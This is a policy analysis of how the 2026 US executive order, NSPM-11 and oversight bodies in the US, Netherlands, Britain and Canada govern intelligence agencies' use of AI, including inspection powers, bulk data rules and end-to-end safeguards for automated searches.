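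The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns models that companies are about to release. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a model can hack and to set the threshold for calling it a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners". The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

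Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reported that Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, hours before he was due to sign it. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can decline the program but not the label. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn why its model qualified.

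The NSA already tested models under the 2024 rules. NSM-25 gave it 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could assist hackers. But the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, was then the developers' main contact and led the unclassified testing. Under the 2026 order, the NSA's director makes the key decision, and Commerce is among the departments consulted.

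The NSA is a sensible choice because few organisations know as much about breaking into computers. It also has a conflict of interest, since a model that finds unknown flaws would help it spy. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but leaves the details to a framework that the White House has decided not to publish. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classified the tests but not the framework.

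According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the White House meeting in August agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained about the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) in mid-October. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA, after receiving a model for testing, may also use it in its own operations, or whether it must tell developers about the flaws that model finds in their software.

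The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and willing companies. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and decide which patches go out first. If it works, it could reduce the flood of reports and hurried patches that followed Mythos.

On 29 September six AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump, promising internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called this "self-policing". The accord concerns the companies' conduct and does not restrict how agencies use the models.

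### How much the rules changed

The privacy group EPIC concluded in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration had removed the guardrails. The public texts largely support this. NSPM-11 cancels NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and it contains no list of high-impact uses, no compulsory risk assessment and no inventory. EPIC's conclusion was premature when it was published, because it came only four days after the memorandum and did not mention the governance policy due in September. That deadline has now passed without a public policy, so the conclusion is harder to dismiss, although a secret policy may contain safeguards.

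EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although the law also protects other people, such as permanent residents. The wording cannot take away rights that the Constitution or Section 702 provides, and the same passage also requires agencies to respect constitutional protections. But the wording could still mislead an official who relied on the memorandum to decide whose privacy to protect.

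Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, assess the memorandum more favourably in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon and co-wrote the study of automation bias in nine countries, finds "more continuity than change". He is right about much of the two memoranda, which both call for faster buying, more computing power, more technical staff and a human chain of command. In its fact sheet, the White House blames NSM-25 for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies", yet NSM-25 directed officials to make the market more competitive and give agencies a wide range of systems. The fact sheet's complaint about "ideological mandates" has more basis, since the 2024 framework told chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion.

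Horowitz's comparison is weaker for the framework, which contained most of the specific duties and has no public replacement. The threat to end suppliers' contracts is also new. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. A policy's wording can't settle that, but NSPM-11 depends more on trust than its predecessor did because it leaves more to officials' discretion and gives outsiders less to check.

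Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's Chief Responsible AI Officer, argues that NSPM-11 treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Its requirements for testing, reliability and control support his reading. But the two can conflict, for example when a model fails its test in the week a commander needs it. The 2024 framework barred the agency from using such a model unless the chief AI officer waived the rule. NSPM-11 has no public rule for that case. Nguyen also says the planned system includes "independent evaluation", a phrase that does not appear in the memorandum.

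Nguyen contrasts the Biden administration's use of a civilian standards body with Trump's decision to bring testing inside the national security agencies. The contrast holds for tests of dangerous abilities in new models. But NSM-25 had already left agencies responsible for testing the AI they planned to use, so the change for the NSA's report-drafting tool is smaller than he suggests.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into the coming defence and intelligence bills, including the revised weapons rules, the accountability provisions and the ban on unlawful surveillance, and to fund independent evaluation. A law would stay in force after the president who signed it left office, but one that banned only "unlawful" surveillance would leave the march example unresolved. Congress could also bring back the public count of waivers, which would show how often agencies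 skipped a safeguard but not what any system does. Horowitz also urges Congress to use the annual defence bill to oversee military AI, though he notes growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules.

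## Independent inspection in the United States, the Netherlands, Britain and Canada

Rules such as NSPM-11 do little good if faults go unnoticed, and independent inspectors are often the only outsiders who could find a fault in a classified system. Their powers vary widely between and within countries.

| Body | What it may see | When it acts | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general of the NSA and the Department of Defense (US) | The agencies' records, including classified ones | Mostly afterwards | No, they recommend changes |
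| PCLOB (US) | Classified records on counterterrorism programmes | Mostly afterwards, though it can also advise beforehand | No |
| TIB (Netherlands) | Requests for permission, and further details it asks for | Before | Yes, by ruling a request unlawful |
| CTIVD (Netherlands) | The services' own systems and files | During and afterwards | For some operations, since 2024 |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Britain) | Warrant applications and agency records | Before and afterwards | By refusing a warrant, but not by an inspection finding alone |
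| Intelligence Commissioner (Canada) | A minister's authorisation and the reasons for it | Before | Yes, by refusing approval |
| NSIRA (Canada) | Everything except cabinet secrets | Afterwards | No |

The bodies that can refuse permission mostly decide whether an agency may use a power, such as tapping a cable. They don't normally approve the classifier that later sorts the messages, so an agency may replace it several times under one approval. Inspectors can examine the classifier afterwards, but most can only recommend changes.

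### The NSA's incomplete list of AI tools

In August 2020 the Department of Defense's inspector general began evaluating how the NSA was building AI into its signals intelligence work. According to a memo from the DoD Office of Inspector General, it ended this evaluation to start again jointly with the NSA's own inspector general. The two offices announced the joint evaluation a year later and issued their report on 17 October 2022, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report is classified. The office's web page mentions a copy in its reading room for released records, but the ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act* (2024) stated 17 months after the report was issued that the public had not received even a declassified version.

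The public account of the inspection is a short summary in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023). The inspectors found that the NSA had taken steps to adopt AI but needed to improve its inventory of AI tools and its rules for documenting them. Inspectors can't examine a tool that is missing from the inventory, so a weak inventory undermines later checks. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Department of Defense. The summary gives no error rates and does not indicate whether the inspectors tested any tool.

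Lack of access does not seem to have been the problem, since the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had cooperated fully and had not tried to restrict access to its records during the six months in which the evaluation appeared. An intelligence service can also keep an inventory. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had made one, though the bureau was still in the early stages of using AI.

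A president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including Robert Storch, who had been the NSA's inspector general until December 2022 and then the Defense Department's.

The ACLU sued in April 2024 for the full evaluation, the NSA's AI plans and any studies of the risks to privacy. Its page on the case, last updated that May, lists the suit as ongoing (ACLU, 2024). In June 2025, *Parties* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that the parties to two lawsuits over Defense Department and NSA AI records were negotiating requests or that production of records had begun. It did not name the ACLU, and the evaluation does not appear to have been released since. Such suits can succeed. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* draws on an inspector general's report that the group obtained by suing.

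### An oversight board with one member

At a public PCLOB forum on AI in counterterrorism on 11 July 2024, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, described how AI might nominate people for surveillance under Section 702 because they resemble the hundreds of thousands of people targeted before. Because the law does not require a target to be suspected of wrongdoing, a reviewer who checked only whether each nominee met the legal standard might approve almost all of them.

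In *Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, Bogen (2024) wanted the board to find out who makes the final decision, how far they defer to the software and how agencies test it. She accepted that the board might not be able to look "under the hood" itself, but said it could make agencies show that they had.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) suggested asking how often human reviewers override the software, which can be measured. If reviewers accept 999 nominations in 1,000, either the software is excellent or they have stopped checking. An inspector could tell which by reassessing 100 accepted cases without seeing the software's recommendation.

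The board does not appear to have published a report answering these questions. According to EPIC (2025), the White House removed the board's chair and two other members, all Democrats, in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a part-time member. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum.

Two of the removed members sued. In May 2025 a judge ruled their dismissals illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). An appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July (D.C. Circuit, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025), then paused the case while the Supreme Court considered a related one (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). Mathur-Ashton reported on 17 November 2026 that the members'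 lawyer had argued the case before a panel of judges (*Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026). No decision appears to have followed.

The board's staff have kept working under a policy the full board adopted in October 2024. Their April 2026 study, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), states that no quorum of the board voted on it. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU said it "should not be taken seriously", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

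That goes too far, because the Justice Department's inspector general reached almost the same compliance figure. But a board also decides what to ask and what to recommend. In 2023 three of the five members wanted searches for Americans to require the surveillance court's approval, and Williams was one of the two who disagreed. By 2026 no one on the board remained to argue for the majority's position.

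The loss of a quorum also matters abroad. Travis LeBlanc, one of the members who sued, told Just Security that Europeans were concerned about the agreement that lets companies send personal data to the United States, because the agreement relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

### Software that predicts breaches of the rules

AI can also help inspectors. The NSA audits its analysts' queries, and its technicians realised they could train software on past audits. Dean Souleles, a technology adviser in the office of the director of national intelligence, said the resulting software could predict whether a query was reportable "with pretty high accuracy", according to Defense One's *Spies Like AI* (2020). He gave no figure, and said the aim was to speed up human oversight without replacing it.

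Suppose analysts run 100,000 queries in a month and 500 of them are reportable breaches of the rules. Auditors who check 5,000 queries at random will find about 25 of the breaches. If software catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other queries, it will flag 5,425 in total. Auditors who check all of those will find 450 breaches, 18 times as many as in the random check, for slightly more work.

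More than nine in ten of those flags are false alarms, as they would be in a system like SKYNET. But a false alarm in compliance checking takes an auditor only a few minutes to review and puts nobody under suspicion of terrorism, so this is one of the safest uses of a classifier in an intelligence agency.

The 50 missed breaches are still a problem. Software trained on past audits learns the kinds of breach that auditors already recognise. It could not have caught the FBI's use of search filters, because the bureau did not record that use as queries. If auditors stopped looking at unflagged queries, they would miss new kinds of breach, and the next version of the software would not learn to detect them. Checking a random sample of a few hundred unflagged queries each month would help.

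WRAL's *NSA watchdog finds 'concerns' with searches of Americans' communications* reported the NSA inspector general's finding that a query tool did not automatically block certain searches that used identifiers known to belong to Americans. Comparing each search with a list of those identifiers would have caught these breaches without AI. The Washington Times (2022) quoted the inspector general's finding that the agency had not finished a check to warn analysts before a query ran. The NSA replied that it had several other processes to keep queries within the rules.

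### Dutch approval and supervision

Two bodies oversee the Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and its military counterpart, the MIVD. The TIB, a small board, rules on requests to use the most intrusive powers, after a minister has approved them and before the services act. The CTIVD, a review committee, then checks how the services use those powers. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 lets the CTIVD halt some operations, though its decisions can be appealed to the country's highest administrative court.

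The TIB can ask for more information or a presentation when a request is unclear. It assessed 4,445 requests in 2024, about 18 every working day, and more in 2025. At that pace, it can judge whether a request makes legal sense, but it would struggle to check whether a classifier does what the request describes.

The TIB therefore depends on the CTIVD to supervise operations after they are approved, and said it would assess requests under the temporary law only if the CTIVD was able to do so. The CTIVD was ready from 1 October 2025, but admitted that it could not yet supervise automated analysis of data from bulk interception, the kind of analysis for which it most needed technical skill. The CTIVD's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, describes supervision of the temporary law as completed during the year, but it is unclear whether that includes automated analysis.

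In 2026 the CTIVD published an investigation of bulk datasets, large collections of data mostly about people whom the services are not investigating and never will. It made 13 recommendations and warned that AI could make such data more useful and more intrusive. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, summarises the findings: too many people had access to the data, and the services kept it too long and used it for purposes the rules did not allow.

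The government attributed many of the problems to technical management and said the services were building software to end an analyst's access automatically when the permission expired. This would fix a common failure but, as with Unit 8200's model, it would not undo any training on data the services should have deleted.

The services filter a tapped data stream to limit what they keep, and approval of the tap rests partly on this filter. CTIVD's earlier report *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* explains that the law also lets them search the stream with selectors from other investigations. The committee questioned whether legislators had foreseen this. A model that searches by meaning could widen such reuse, because the services could use one stored stream to answer questions nobody had thought of when the TIB approved the tap.

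### Canada's review of AI

Canada's signals intelligence agency is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must approve the minister's authorisation before CSE carries out certain foreign intelligence and cybersecurity work. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, reviews the work afterwards. NSIRA can demand almost any document, but CSE may reject its recommendations.

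In early 2026 NSIRA told ministers that it was reviewing how Canada's security agencies use and govern AI. It does not appear to have published the results, or any earlier report devoted to AI at CSE.

The clearest published finding on automated processing at CSE comes from NSIRA's predecessor, the CSE Commissioner. Before CSE shared metadata with its Five Eyes allies, its software was supposed to mask details that could identify Canadians. In 2013 CSE discovered that the software was not masking some of these details properly, and it later suspended the sharing. The commissioner, Jean-Pierre Plouffe, concluded that the failure was unintentional but that CSE had broken the law by not taking enough care. Parliament received his public report in January 2016, more than two years after the discovery.

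In 2025 CSE acknowledged a similar failure. Between 2020 and 2023 it had shared information with foreign partners without properly removing details about Canadians. CSE found both faults itself, which reflects well on its internal checks but also suggests that later reviewers depend heavily on an agency's honesty about its own software. NSIRA's recommendations also cannot recover data that allies have already copied.

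### Britain's rules on bulk datasets

Britain combines approval and inspection in one office. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant for bulk interception, and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and employs inspectors who visit the agencies. A panel of scientists advises the office on technology.

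A 2024 amending act relaxed the rules for bulk personal datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, such as news articles or public records. A judicial commissioner approves a category of datasets, and an agency can then normally add datasets to it without further approval. Agencies had argued that the older rules slowed their access to data for training AI, even when companies and universities could use the same data freely. David Anderson, a senior lawyer and member of the House of Lords, largely supported the change in an independent review in 2023.

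There is a good case for lighter rules when an agency wants a million news articles to teach a model Russian, but a weaker one when it combines datasets. A sports club's published results, a property register and old forum posts may each reveal little, but a model that links them could show where somebody lives, when they are away and what they believe. Commissioners who approve datasets by category may not see that combination beforehand, so the later inspection has to examine what the model can infer as well as the list of datasets.

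In a 2021 paper, *Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ promised fairness, transparency and accountability in its use of AI. The paper predates the spread of large language models and contains no test results.

*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023), written by Ardi Janjeva, Muffy Calder and Marion Oswald for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, considers in more detail what an inspector should ask. It concludes that automated analysis can reduce intrusion by keeping people from reading irrelevant messages, or increase it by revealing things that no single record shows. It proposes judging each tool on factors that include its data, results and design, and how much a person inspects. This is more demanding than the US surveillance court's approach, which treated processing before anyone reads the results as a small intrusion.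 It is also harder to apply, because two inspectors could weigh the same factors differently.

### End-to-end safeguards in one automated search

The European Court of Human Rights has set minimum standards for bulk interception that bind Britain and the Netherlands but not the United States or Canada. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, decided on 25 May 2021, campaigners and journalists challenged the British surveillance that Snowden had revealed. The court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk. It held that the intrusion begins with interception and grows at each later stage, so the law must provide "end-to-end safeguards". The state must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, and the operation must have independent authorisation at the start, supervision, and independent review afterwards.

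The older British law failed in three ways. A minister authorised interception without independent approval, applications did not describe the categories of selectors, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors tied to a particular person. Britain had already replaced that law with the 2016 act, which added judges to the authorisation process.

Suppose GCHQ taps a cable carrying ten million messages a day and uses a language model to find people helping an arms dealer in Dubai evade sanctions. The model lists 20 people, including a freight clerk in Rotterdam who joked in an email about "losing" a crate.

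| Stage | What the judgment requires | What that could mean for this search |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Independent approval of the purpose and scope | The judicial commissioner learns which cable GCHQ will tap, why, and that a model will sort the messages |
| Selection | A description of the kinds of selectors, and prior approval for those tied to a person | The application describes the question and the model, and an official approves each name before an analyst searches for it |
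| Examination | Reading only what is necessary and proportionate | The analyst reads the clerk's original email before reporting anything about him |
| Storage and sharing | Limits on keeping material and safeguards on passing it on | GCHQ deletes irrelevant messages and the scores attached to them, and corrects any report it has sent to allies |
| Supervision and review | Independent bodies with power to act on breaches | Inspectors can see the question, the model's version, its scores and every name it produced |

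The entries in the last column are inferences, because the judgment concerned selectors, not language models. Selection is the hardest stage to adapt. GCHQ can list phone numbers in advance for an official to approve, but the clerk's name becomes a selector only when the model outputs it. One solution is to show the analyst the relevant passage with the name hidden, and to require approval before revealing it. The analyst might then read the joke about the crate and not ask for the name. Masking would work less well for a message with identifying details in every line.

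The judgment sets no standard of accuracy. If the model wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless messages, it would flag about 1,000 a day from this cable. The analyst's list of 20 would not show that number, so an inspector judging proportionality should ask for the false positive rate as well as the list.

The clerk could also complain to Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret evidence and order an agency to destroy material. Complainants do not have to prove that an agency watched them, so the clerk's complaint would not fail for lack of such evidence, as Ahmad Zaidan's American lawsuit did. But he is unlikely to complain about a search he does not know about, so he depends mainly on the inspectors.

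### Speed and secrecy

Agencies object that inspection slows their work, and there is some evidence for this. The PCLOB's staff reported that the government gave "audit fatigue", paperwork and fear of punishment as possible reasons for the fall in FBI searches for information about Americans. Every such search now gets one review beforehand and two audits afterwards. An agent who decides that a search is not worth the trouble may miss a threat, and the audits would not detect this because they cover only searches that were made.

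The reviews did not keep reducing the number of searches, which rose from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025. Part of the rise may come from the FBI's filter searches, which the bureau now records, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Reviewing each of the 7,413 searches three times would mean about 22,000 reviews a year. At 20 minutes each, they would take a modest amount of staff time, roughly 7,400 hours or the work of about four people.

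If AI agents turned each of those 7,413 searches into 100 automated ones, the same rule would require the work of more than 400 people. An agency could instead let one approval cover a defined task, with software logging each search and inspectors checking a sample. That would preserve speed, provided the task was narrow and the software stopped when a search went outside it.

Delay matters most before an operation. British law already lets a minister issue some warrants urgently, but a judicial commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve them. That may be soon enough for an automated search if the results stay inside the agency, but it is too late if the software has already passed a name to an ally or put somebody on a no-fly list. Inspection afterwards causes almost no delay, particularly if inspectors can read the logs themselves without asking analysts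 to assemble files.

The agencies' second objection, that inspection exposes their methods, applies mainly to publishing the findings. The PCLOB's staff gave Congress and the White House a classified version of their 2026 report with significant additional information, and published the rest. The NSA's inspector general disclosed weaknesses in the agency's AI inventory without naming any tools. Snowden's leaks revealed more about methods than any watchdog's report.

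Some figures should nevertheless stay secret. If GCHQ announced that its speech recognition failed on 40% of calls in one dialect, the people it was listening to could switch to that dialect. Inspectors with security clearance need that figure, because innocent speakers of the dialect are the most likely to have their words misreported. The public could be told how many tools the inspectors tested, how many failed, and whether the agency stopped using those that failed.
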